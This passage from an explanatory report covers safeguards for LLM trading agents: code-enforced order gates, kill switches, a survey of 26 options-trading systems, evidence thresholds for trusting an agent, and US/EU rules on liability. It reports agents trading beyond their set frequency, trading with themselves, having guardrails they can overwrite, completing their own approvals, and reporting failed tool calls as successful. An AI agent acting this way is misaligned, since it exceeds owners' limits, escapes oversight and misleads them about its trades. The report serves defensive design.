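so it can spend 89% of its ether in less than an hour. The limit gives the owner time to notice a problem but does not cap the total.

The slippage limit worked similarly. If a swap should return 1,000 tokens and the limit is 1%, the swap fails unless it returns at least 990. At the loosest setting, 500 tokens would be enough, so a rule in code can still provide little protection.

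The sliders that worked through the prompt were less dependable. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, DX Terminal Pro agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 3.95% of runs when the owner insisted on trading in the written strategy, compared with 1.51% otherwise. In the laboratory's later fleet, agents routinely followed written strategies over the frequency slider and traded far more often than the slider was supposed to allow.

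*TradeGauntlet* offers a more direct comparison. Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, which wastes fees and can look like market manipulation. Adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the prompt reduced this to 2 of 30, and a rule in code that rejected any order matching the account's own waiting orders reduced it to zero. As Nandi and colleagues point out, the zero is guaranteed because the rule blocks exactly the trades being counted, so it isn't evidence that the agent behaved well in other ways. With the reminder, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, completed fewer trades and showed no detectable improvement in conduct.

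Prompt rules are still useful. An agent whose prompt states its limits wastes fewer runs on orders that the gate will reject, and some instructions, such as "avoid companies with weak management", are too vague for code to enforce. But any limit that the owner relies on to prevent a serious loss should be in code.

### What a kill switch stops

A gate checks one order at a time, while a kill switch stops an agent that seems to be malfunctioning. A kill switch can do three different things, and an owner can't tell from the name which will happen.

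| Action | What it prevents | What can still lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Further decisions by the agent | Waiting orders and open positions |
| Cancel waiting orders | Trades that have not happened yet | Open positions |
| Close positions | Later price losses | The closing trades, if prices are poor |

Robinhood's pause, as its employee terms described it, performs only the first action. DX Terminal Pro gave owners a pause button and separate controls for closing the vault and for emergency liquidation. In *Beyond Forecasting*, one automatic control closes any position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost. Another blocks new positions when the whole account has fallen too far from its peak, but leaves existing positions open.

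Canceling every waiting order can be a mistake, because some may be there to sell a position if its price falls. Canceling those removes the protection just when the owner has lost confidence in the agent. A good switch keeps these exit orders, cancels the rest, and never stops the owner from canceling an order. The *TradeGauntlet* gate blocks new orders from an account that has at least 20 recent orders and has canceled more than 90% of them, but it always accepts cancellations.

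An automatic switch can react to a daily loss, a burst of orders, repeated rejections, or a mismatch between the agent's records and the broker's. A burst is the easiest of these to detect. The faulty agent in the earlier loss model placed ten $1,000 orders a minute and lost $1,500 in half an hour. A limit of five orders an hour would have stopped it after 30 seconds, when it had lost about $25.

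A loss limit is harder to set because good agents also lose money on some days. If an account normally moves up or down by about 1% a day and the moves follow a bell curve, a 1% limit would stop a good agent about one day in six. A 3% limit would do so only about once in 740 trading days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so false alarms would be more common. An owner who chooses the 1% limit will probably get tired of the false alarms and switch it off.

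The owner, the broker and an automatic monitor should all be able to use the switch, but the agent should not be able to reset it. This safeguard is missing from OpenProphet, an open-source agent published under the name of Jake Nesler, the engineer who lost $30 on Kalshi. Wang and Saxena found that all its guardrails are in one object that the agent can overwrite with a single call. The switch should also run outside the agent's computer, where an intruder or a crash could disable it.

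### When stopping adds to the loss

Closing a position quickly can be expensive when there are few buyers. Suppose an agent holds 2,000 shares in a small company, quoted at $10. Buyers are offering $9.90 for the first 500 shares, $9.60 for the next 500, $9.00 for the next and $8.00 for the last. If the kill switch sells everything at once, the owner receives

500 × ($9.90 + $9.60 + $9.00 + $8.00) = $18,250,

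which is $1,750 less than the quoted value. If the switch was set to act after a loss of $600, the sale nearly quadruples the total loss to $2,350.

If new buyers keep arriving at $9.90, the owner could instead sell 500 shares every hour and lose only $200. The price could fall in the meantime, but selling slowly comes out worse only if the remaining 1,500 shares sell for an average price below about $8.87. When many agents have the same trigger, they compete for the same few buyers, which makes the fast sale even more expensive.

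Shares bought with cash have a known maximum loss, so the switch can usually block new orders and leave the decision to sell to a person. A leveraged position or an uncovered option could lose more than the account holds while that person decides, so it needs to be closed automatically, preferably in stages and with limit prices.

Blocking new orders can also do damage if it happens halfway through a hedge. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of shares and plans to sell short $10,000 of an index fund, so that a general market fall would cost the owner little. The switch triggers after the purchase and blocks the short sale. If the market and the shares fall 8% overnight, the owner loses $800 instead of roughly nothing.

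A common compromise is to let a halted agent place only orders that close existing positions. That would not help here, because the short sale opens a new position even though it reduces overall risk. The gate should instead check before the first trade that its limits allow both trades. If a halt still comes between them, somebody has to complete the hedge or sell the shares.

### Twenty-six options systems

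Wang and Saxena's October 2026 study of options-trading agents is the broadest count of products that enforce such controls. They found 765 projects on GitHub, narrowed these to 468 with a keyword filter, then read those and kept the 215 that met their definition of an options agent. Most were very new, and 129 had appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest.

The researchers then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. These systems included all eight brokers' interfaces and both academic systems that they found, and all seven eligible open-source projects with at least 20 stars (bookmarks from other users). They picked the other nine to cover a wider range of designs. A safeguard counted as full if code, settings or the platform's policy enforced it outside the model. It counted as partial if it depended on the model following an instruction, was optional, or could be cleared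 by the agent.

Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, and 17 can do so without requiring a person's approval. Ten of those 17 have no approval step. The other seven have one, but either the agent can complete it alone, it stays off until the user turns it on, or the documentation explains how to disable it. For example, one open-source project for Charles Schwab accounts asks for approval through the chat service Discord unless the user starts it with an option called "jesus-take-the-wheel".

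Thirteen systems can incur unlimited losses, including six of the eight broker interfaces. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, ten fully enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, five fully enforce monitoring with a kill switch, and four calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade. None of the 13 systems exposed to unlimited losses is among those four.

The table shows the eight broker interfaces.

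| Interface | Must a person approve every order? | Largest loss | Pre-trade limit outside the model | Maximum loss enforced before the trade | Monitoring and kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | No | Unlimited | None documented | None documented | Partial |
| Public | No | Unlimited | None documented | None documented | Partial |
| Webull | No | Unlimited | None documented | None documented | Partial |
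| tastytrade | No | Unlimited | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Interactive Brokers | Yes | Unlimited | Full | None documented | None documented |
| TradeStation | Yes | Unlimited | Full | None documented | Partial |
| Alpaca | No | Large but finite | Partial | Full | None documented |
| Robinhood | No | Large but finite | Partial | Full | Full |

Robinhood and Alpaca avoid unlimited losses because they do not allow agents to sell uncovered options, but their agents can still lose a large sum by selling a cash-secured put. Webull's code contains limits on order value and quantity, but its checks on option orders never use them. Knight Capital had a similar problem in 2012, when its $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

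None of the 26 systems fully authenticates the sources of its text or checks market data against an independent feed, although some instruct the model to be careful. Currently, an owner who wants the input checks described earlier would therefore have to build them.

These counts come from public documents, not from tests with live orders. They leave out safeguards that brokers use but do not describe, and include safeguards that users have switched off. US brokers are legally required to check orders, so some of the limits marked "none documented" probably exist. The scores are also for a single date. Wang and Saxena scored Robinhood's order tool as allowing option spreads, but Finder reported in mid-November that agents could not place them.

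One person scored the first 13 systems, and a language model helped score the other 13. No second person scored them independently, so the line between full and partial scores is uncertain. The hand-picked projects make the overall results look better than they are for widely used products. Six of the ten systems with a full pre-trade limit are hand-picked projects, and only four of the other 15 systems that can place orders have one.

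### Why a size limit and a human can both miss a dangerous option

A limit on the number of contracts sold allows the earlier option spread with or without its protective put. A limit on notional value can allow only the dangerous version. For example, a $15,000 limit would reject the spread, which has a notional value of $19,500 (100 shares at $100 plus 100 at $95), but accept the uncovered put, which has a notional value of $10,000.

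Wang and Saxena write that four of the 13 systems with no limit on losses enforce a cap on order size. But their scoring rules also count mandatory human approval as a pre-trade limit, and three of the four are the systems that require approval for every order, so those three may have no numerical cap. Either way, all four have a full score for pre-trade limits and can still lose an unlimited amount.

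Approval fails because an order without its protective put looks routine to the customer. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require approval, but the customer can still approve an uncovered call if the account allows it.

Some approval steps don't involve a person. Before an agent can place an order at tastytrade, it has to test the order and get a token, which it must use within 60 seconds. The same agent requests and uses the token, so this step can catch a careless mistake but not a deliberate or manipulated order.

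Asking the owner to approve only the riskiest orders might make better use of their attention. The DX team trained a program to flag the 10% of orders most likely to end in liquidation. It caught 71 of 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a simpler method. But about nine in ten flagged orders did not end in liquidation, and the team calls the result provisional.

Wang and Saxena's main remedy is for the broker to calculate the largest possible loss and reject any order for which it is unlimited or above the account's cap. The calculation is simple when all the options expire on the same day. Profit changes in a straight line between neighboring strikes, so the largest loss must occur at a share price of zero, at one of the strikes, or as the price rises without limit. For the earlier spread, the broker checks only three share prices, $0, $95 and $100, and finds a largest loss of $400. Without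 the protective put, the loss at $0 is $9,900, so the broker rejects the order if the cap is $500. With calls, the broker also has to check that the account has bought at least as many as it has sold, or owns enough shares to cover the difference, because otherwise the loss is unlimited.

The two researchers want the broker to run the same test on each leg separately, in case only one of them trades. Taken literally, this would ban every spread that includes a sold call, because a sold call on its own can lose an unlimited amount. A broker could make an exception when both legs trade as a single order. One of the small projects in the study, alpaca-options-agent, already sends its spreads this way.

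The broker has to recalculate the largest possible loss when the agent closes a position. Selling the protective put closes a position, but if the other put is still open, the sale raises the largest possible loss from about $400 to nearly $9,900. A kill switch that allows all closing orders would allow that sale.

When a trade needs the customer's approval, Wang and Saxena recommend sending the request through a channel the agent does not control and showing the broker's figure for the largest possible loss. They also recommend tying the approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the order's exact contents, so that the agent cannot change the order after it is approved.

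They also suggest that brokers give agents their own permission level for options, separate from the customer's. Brokers base the customer's level on experience and finances, which don't indicate how the software will behave. A level that excluded uncovered options would remove the risk of unlimited loss from the six broker interfaces without any change to the agents. It would not stop an agent from overpaying for options within its cap. An agent could still lose $4,000 by losing $400 on each of ten permitted trades, so the owner also needs a daily loss limit.

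## How much evidence justifies giving an agent more money or freedom?

After a few good months, an owner may want to raise an agent's limits or stop approving its trades. That decision depends on whether the agent makes money and, separately, whether it is safe from rare, large failures. An agent that loses 1% a month to fees may never have a large failure. The agent in the earlier ten-year example gains 2% in a normal month but has a 1% chance each month of losing everything. It has a 79% chance of getting through its first two years without a failure, and its results would look excellent throughout.

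### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of a serious failure every day, and one day's result doesn't affect the next. The chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

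When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, 60 days without a failure put the upper limit on an agent's failure rate at 5% a day. The true rate is probably lower, but 60 days are too few to rule out 5%. At that rate, the agent would have about a two in three chance of failing within the next 21 trading days.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. An owner whose agent has never had a disaster is in much the same position.

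The rule gives discouraging answers for the decisions discussed earlier. Skipping isolation made sense only if the agent failed in fewer than 1 in 6,500 months. Showing that would take

3 × 6,500 = 19,500 clean months,

or 1,625 years. Even the smaller decision to let the agent trade with $5,000 instead of $1,000, which made sense below one failure in 200 months, would take 600 clean months, or 50 years. A clean record therefore can't justify giving up the separate account. The choice between $1,000 and $5,000 has to depend mostly on how much the owner can afford to lose.

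Running 200 copies of an agent for three months could produce 600 agent-months of experience, but all 600 count as evidence only if the copies fail independently, as the earlier example of a shared fault showed.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average US driver. Other evidence reduces the distance required, but not by enough. Assessors who were already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles.

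### When the agent or the market changes

The rule of three also assumes a constant failure rate, which a new model or prompt may change. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), also about self-driving cars, the old version's failure-free miles count fully for a new version only if the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. Few owners of a language-model agent can be certain of that.

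If an owner is only partly confident that old evidence still applies after a change, that evidence is worth little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 clean test drives in one setting counted as only about 120 in another, even though the second setting had fewer difficult situations. At that ratio, 60 clean days before a prompt change would count as about seven afterwards, which would rule out only failure rates above roughly 35% a day. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few days.) The ratio depends on the example's assumptions, so an owner shouldn't apply it literally, but counting the old record in full would clearly be a mistake.

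Market conditions also change, even if nobody modifies the agent. An agent that fails only when prices fall 5% in a day could run for 60 days without failing because no such fall occurred. Owners can learn more by counting the difficult situations an agent has handled, such as sharp price falls, data outages and restarts, than by counting days. They can also create some of these situations in a simulator, for example by freezing the price feed or restarting the agent while an order is open. An hour of such tests may reveal a fault that would take years to appear in live trading.

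### How long does it take to show skill?

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, a measure of how much they vary. An agent that beats the safe investment by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for an ordinary investment.

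The average of T yearly returns has a standard error, or typical error due to luck, of the standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing the average return by this error gives the t-statistic. As *Sharpe Ratio* (2023) explains, it equals the ratio times the square root of the number of returns:

t = Sharpe ratio × √T.

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. An agent with an annual ratio of 1 needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2, because 1 × √4 = 2. A ratio of 2 takes one year, and a ratio of 0.5 takes 16. Bad luck can also hide skill, so an agent with a true ratio of 1 has only about an even chance of showing a t-statistic of 2 after four years.

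Measuring returns daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait. A year has about 252 trading days, so an owner has 252 times as many returns, but the daily ratio is √252 times smaller and the two effects cancel out.

Jake Nesler's simulated account shows how little one good month proves. The Los Angeles Times reports that it gained 7% in 30 days, beating the S&P 500 by about 2.5 percentage points. If the account typically moved 10% a month, which seems a modest guess given that it was down as much as 22% at one point, the t-statistic was about 0.25. Nesler would need the same average result for 64 months to reach a t-statistic of 2. He was cautious too, saying that anybody could make money on options with "dumb luck".

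Choosing the best of several agents makes it harder to tell skill from luck. Some Robinhood customers have agents compete in this way. If 20 agents have no skill, there is about a 37% chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 2. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports almost no relationship between an agent's rank in one period and its rank in the next in the later DX fleet. The correlation was 0.018, where 1 would mean the same order both times. Identical setups started 15 minutes apart also produced very different results. In one case, one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

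A large number of trades can also give false confidence. Positions that agents open on the same day tend to rise or fall together, and the DX team found that treating each one as separate made its margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the fleet's 6,400 closed positions were worth only about

6,400 / 2.5² ≈ 1,000 independent ones.

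The Sharpe ratio is also a poor guide to safety. If an agent gains exactly 2% every month and then loses everything, its monthly returns have a standard deviation of zero before the loss, which makes its Sharpe ratio infinite.

### What simulated trading leaves out

Simulation can produce a long record without risking money, but it leaves out some large costs. The DX fleet's simulator filled every order at the current price, with no slippage. The median closed position lost 0.33%, and would have lost about 0.43% if entering and leaving the position had each cost another 0.05%.

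The simulator also applied no funding to any of its 14,596 trades. Funding is a regular payment between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures that keeps the contract's price close to the asset's. A trader may pay or receive it. Some agents reported receiving funding, although the simulator never paid any.

Late liquidation in a simulator can make a losing trade look profitable. Suppose an agent puts $1,000 behind a $5,000 position, and the price falls 12%, then rises to 5% above where it started. A simulator that liquidates only after a fall of nearly 20% records a $250 gain, but an exchange that liquidates after a 10% fall would have closed the position at a loss of about $500. The DX simulator's liquidations came about twice as late as the real exchange's, so its results may include many trades like this one.

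These omissions do not explain why the fleet did badly. From June 8 to July 26, it lost $217,000 after fees and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Missing costs matter most when an agent appears slightly profitable, because a small real cost could remove the whole gain.

Replaying recorded situations leaves out even more, because each situation is fixed and the agent's order can't affect what it sees next. The model may also have learned during training how prices moved afterwards, so it is better to use only situations from after its training data ends. The DX team wrote that its own replay test of several models gives no information about live profit and loss. Replay is still an inexpensive way to check whether a new prompt causes duplicate orders or invented rules.

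### Releasing an agent in stages

A staged release starts with tests that risk no money, then adds money slowly. The conditions below are invented, but an owner should write down similar ones before the first trade, when no one can yet cite good results to justify an exception.

| Stage | Condition for moving up | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent handles every planted fault, with no order outside its limits | Not applicable |
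| Simulation at current prices | 60 trading days with no unexplained order, and results that include estimated costs | Any change of model or prompt: return to replay |
| Real balance of $500 | 120 clean trading days, costs close to the estimate, and a successful test of the kill switch | A duplicate order or a mismatch with the broker's records: return to simulation |
| Larger balance | Grows only in proportion to the number of clean days | A serious fault or the loss of 10%: return to $500 |

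The rule of three gives one way to set how fast the balance grows in the last stage. After 60 clean days, the upper limit on the daily chance of total failure is 5%, so with a $500 balance the upper limit on average losses from total failure is $25 a day. If the balance doubles to $1,000 when the clean record reaches 120 days, the limit is 2.5% × $1,000, which is still $25. At this pace, the balance reaches $5,000 after 600 trading days, or about two years and five months.

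None of these conditions requires proof that the agent is profitable, because that would usually take years. Giving the agent more money or freedom is therefore still a bet that it has some skill, and an owner with no particular reason to think it does should stay at $500 or stop.

Bishop and colleagues give staged release a mathematical basis. They suggest asking how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident passes an agreed limit, which they call the confidence horizon. A simplified version starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n clean days, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

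(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the chance of seven more clean days after 60 is 61/68, or about 90%. An owner who accepts a 10% chance of failure can therefore rely on this evidence for about seven more days of operation. Seven agents running at once reach that total in a single day, so a platform that is growing quickly has to review its evidence more often. Bishop and colleagues avoid the assumption about failure rates by starting with a few beliefs that the assessor can defend and calculating the worst case consistent with them. But their method still assumes that accidents are independent and equally likely each time, which is doubtful for agents in a market crash.

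Near misses provide evidence sooner than losses do. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that developers who find and fix the causes of near misses can gain confidence faster than losses occur, if near misses are much more common than losses. For a trading agent, a near miss might be an order that the gate rejected for a stale price. Suppose the gate catches 95% of faulty orders and has rejected 38. About two more have probably got through, and an owner who counts only losses would miss them if neither has lost money yet.

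### What can a $500 balance teach?

The usual objection to starting small is that small orders hardly move the price, so their results may not hold for larger ones. In the earlier small-company example, selling 500 shares cost 1% of their quoted value, while selling all 2,000 at once cost 8.75%. An agent that gains 3% per trade before this cost would profit from the small order but lose money on the large one. Annanay Kapila, a former quantitative trader who now runs an exchange, told the Los Angeles Times that low volume in many event contracts makes it hard for agents to put capital to use quickly or in large amounts.

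An owner can estimate the cost of a large order without placing it. The agent's software can record how many shares other traders are offering at each price and calculate what the order would have cost. The estimate will often be too low, because some offers disappear once a large order starts to trade. The owner should therefore raise the order size gradually and return to smaller orders if the real cost exceeds the estimate.

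A small balance is also enough to reveal many faults in the order path, such as rejected orders or missing protective orders, because these don't depend much on size. Some are common. In one set of DX tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the system reported that they had gone through. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one order in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 orders, which an agent placing five orders a day would reach in 60 trading days.

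### Why limits get looser and stay loose

Owners tend to relax their controls after good results. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article from the professional body for investment analysts, calls this "governance drift". A firm widens a limit because people keep having to override it, never tightens it again, and then uses the system for new tasks because it seems to work. The article doesn't measure how common this is. At Citigroup, only about 3% of the unapproved limit changes described earlier were increases, so frequent changes don't always mean looser limits.

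The money at risk can grow faster than the evidence for trusting an agent. For example, if an owner starts with $1,000 and doubles the balance after every profitable month, the agent controls $32,000 after five profitable months in a row. An agent with no skill has about a 1 in 32 chance of such a streak, and five months without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45% a month.

CFA Institute recommends that firms treat a change of limits as a policy decision and review how often an agent trades close to its limits. A private owner could delay every increase by two days and have it expire after three months unless they renew it. Reductions should take effect immediately.

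Two Sigma, a US investment firm that trades with computer models, settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025. The SEC later brought a case against a former employee, Jian Wu, which it announced in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). It alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had told the firm that the models' forecasts were unique, but his changes made them largely copy other Two Sigma models. The firm then traded in different amounts than it intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them. Wu also faces criminal charges, and the SEC's claims about his conduct have not been proven in court.

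The case is evidence that a firm can keep trusting a model's record after somebody has changed the model. It doesn't fit governance drift well, though CFA Institute calls it a textbook example, because the SEC describes deliberate deception rather than a firm that relaxed its limits after good results. CFA Institute also says the changes went on for nearly four years, but the SEC's dates cover less than two.

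An owner can guard against this by calculating a digest of the agent's prompt, settings and model version when approving the agent. Before each trade, the order gate recalculates the digest from the running version and blocks new positions if it has changed. The check can't detect a change that the model's supplier makes without renaming the version, so the owner should also rerun the replay tests regularly.

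## Who must install the controls, and who bears the loss?

An owner can check their agent before every trade, but only the broker can put checks on its own servers. US and EU rules require brokers and trading firms to have some of the checks described earlier. But those rules mainly protect firms and markets, so a customer whose agent makes a bad but permitted trade will probably bear the loss.

### What US brokers must check

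The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital violated in 2012. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010) applies it to firms that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers), and to firms that let customers trade there through the firm's access.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to run a credit check and an error check before an order goes out. The credit check rejects an order that would take the customer or the broker past a total set in advance. The error check rejects orders whose price or size is unreasonable, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must also block orders for securities that the customer may not trade and keep unauthorized people off its trading systems.

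The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may use software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust the limits. An agent's owner or developer can therefore add checks but cannot loosen the broker's. A broker may hand some legal-compliance checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but must keep the credit and error checks itself. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

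The staff wrote that the controls apply to every order, whether a person typed it or a computer generated it from programmed instructions. They wrote this long before language-model agents existed, but the rule doesn't depend on how a customer decides to trade, so an agent's orders should go through the same checks.

The rule leaves the limits to the broker's judgment, though the broker should be able to explain its choice. It does not apply to futures, which outside agents can trade at Webull. It also doesn't directly cover a retail broker that reaches exchanges only through another broker. The other broker has the duty instead, and it sets one credit limit for the whole retail broker. If that limit were $50 million, an agent that wasted $5,000 would use up 0.01% of it.

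### What EU rules add

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms. Unlike the US rule, it also covers how a firm tests and stops an algorithm.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue | Investment firms that trade by algorithm, give clients direct electronic access or clear other firms' trades |
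| Limits before an order is sent | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated executions, market and credit risk |
| Testing before launch | No specific requirement | Tests outside the live system, repeated after substantial changes |
| Kill switch | No specific requirement | The firm can immediately cancel any or all waiting orders |
| Who sets the limits on clients' orders | The broker | The firm that provides the access |
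| Review | Every year | Every year, with a stress test at twice the recent peak volume |

Before launching an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of assets the algorithm trades, the number, price and value of its orders, and the positions it can build up. These limits resemble the small starting balance in a staged release. The firm also needs a counter that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts about unusual trading must appear within five seconds.

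In February 2026, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on how national regulators should supervise these duties. According to the briefing, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules. Having a person approve each order does not exempt the firm if a computer chose the order's price, timing or size. A block that traders can override doesn't count as a hard block, so the warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed would not have qualified. Firms should also consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component.

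The European Commission's regulation does not mention AI, and ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. When a client is not an investment firm, the firm providing its direct electronic access is solely responsible for compliance. That would be a strong protection if it applied to retail agents, but ESMA's guidance on direct access and AI does not discuss customers who connect an agent to their own brokerage account. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the FCA includes it in its handbook.

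### Why a foolish order can pass every required check

The credit and error checks in Rule 15c3-5 are there to limit the broker's financial exposure. In a cash account the broker has almost none, because the customer's own money pays for each purchase. Suppose an agent with $5,000 trades $1,000 four times a day, and each dollar traded costs half a cent. It loses

4 × $1,000 × 0.005 = $20 a day,

or $4,000 in 200 trading days. The account can afford all 800 orders, and each has a normal price and size. A broker could run every check that the rule requires and still let them all through.

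The EU's limits have the same gap. They must stop orders of "uncommonly large" value, but an order that would ruin someone who has $5,000 is tiny by an exchange's standards.

A broker can't simply reject foolish trades, because the same order may be sensible for one customer and foolish for another. A put on a company's shares protects someone who owns those shares, but for someone who doesn't, it is a bet that the price will fall. The broker may not know about shares the customer holds elsewhere.

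A separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. If the customer's own agent chose the trade, the broker can argue that it did not recommend anything. Robinhood wrote in its employee terms that even its own agent's output is not a recommendation.

### Who pays under the platforms' terms?

Under Robinhood's disclosures for outside agents, customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents", and Robinhood is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. Customers must also make sure the agent works as intended, although Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

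That is easier to defend when the customer picked an outside agent than when Robinhood supplies the agent itself. But Robinhood's terms for employees testing its own agent were at least as strict. They held the user responsible for every trade, including trades placed while the approval setting was missing or broken, and for any market manipulation by the agent, intended or not. Robinhood excluded liability for investment losses as far as the law allowed, and a dissatisfied user's only remedy under the agreement was to stop using the agent. These employees were testing unfinished software and kept their ordinary rights as customers, so the terms for the released product may be more generous.

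Other platforms advertise tighter controls. KESQ's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), a reprint of a Finder article, reports that Public keeps its agents inside its own system and that the crypto exchange Kraken says it will keep a human in the loop. Coinbase compares its spending limits to giving the agent a gift card rather than full access to the account.

Such controls can reduce a loss, but they don't determine who pays if one fails. For example, a customer might set a $100 limit, and the platform might still let through a $1,000 order. That kind of failure is plausible because Webull's code never applies its order limits to options.

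A broker's terms do not decide what regulators or courts may do. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell write on LexBlog that Robinhood's disclosures leave the harder regulatory questions open. Robinhood's employee terms warned that the agent does not record or pass on complaints typed into its chat, so a customer who wants to complain should use the broker's official channel.

### What SIPC covers

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers when a member broker fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. It aims to restore what should be in the account, whatever that is now worth, and does not cover losses from bad trades.

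Suppose an agent bought 100 shares at $50 and the price fell to $10. If the broker then fails and the shares are missing, SIPC would try to restore the 100 shares or their current value of $1,000. It would not pay the $4,000 the owner lost when the price fell. If the broker is still in business, the owner has no SIPC claim. The owner also has no claim when an intruder makes an agent buy $5,000 of nearly worthless options, because the options are still in the account.

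Like crypto, futures at Robinhood have no SIPC protection even if the company fails.

### The June 2026 letter to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about trading agents to SEC chairman Paul Atkins and asked for answers by July 31. Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led the letter.

Foster and Sherman (2026) asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, what liability AI developers have when their agents trade, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had studied herding, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on invented information, prompt injection or social media rumors. They asked about limits on funding and order size, whether the SEC had approved any of these products before launch, and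 whether Congress needs to pass new legislation.

Accounts differ on how many members signed. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* counts seven, and Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight. Seven names appear under the letter: Foster, Sherman, Stephen Lynch, Jim Himes, Sean Casten, Rashida Tlaib and Sylvia Garcia. The press release from Rep. Bill Foster's office, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), also lists Brittany Pettersen, which explains the count of eight but not her absence from the letter.

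The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply from the SEC by August 13, and none seems to have appeared since. The signatories belong to the minority party and sent a request, not a subpoena, so the SEC can answer late, privately or not at all.

### What regulators have said since

Atkins had already said in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. He was giving his own views, not the Commission's. As elmerdata.ai points out, this general principle works when a broker builds the agent, but not when a developer supplies it, a customer connects it and a broker provides the account. It's unclear which of them deployed the tool.

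In October, the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" on AI (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Four days later, the SEC said it would examine how financial firms use AI, to make sure they are protected against cyberattacks (Corso, 2026, *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*). These examinations might reveal weak protection of agents' keys, but they don't determine who pays for a bad trade.

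The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, faces a further difficulty because some of its rules depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. An agent might repeatedly place and cancel orders even though neither its owner nor its developer planned this. In a December 2024 letter, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI but did not explain whose intent would count, according to lawyers writing on LexBlog.

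### Should the customer, the broker or the developer pay?

The argument for making customers pay is that they chose the agent, gave it instructions and money, and would keep any profit. Refunds could also encourage reckless bets. Suppose an agent takes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $5,000, which is worth nothing on average. If the customer can call any loss a malfunction and get it refunded, the bet is worth

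0.5 × $5,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $2,500

to the customer, at the broker's expense.

Customers can't see or change many of the things that cause losses. A customer can decide to deposit only $5,000, but usually can't tell whether the broker calculates the largest possible loss on an option order, or why the model left out a protective option. Testing doesn't solve this, because a rare fault could take years to appear.

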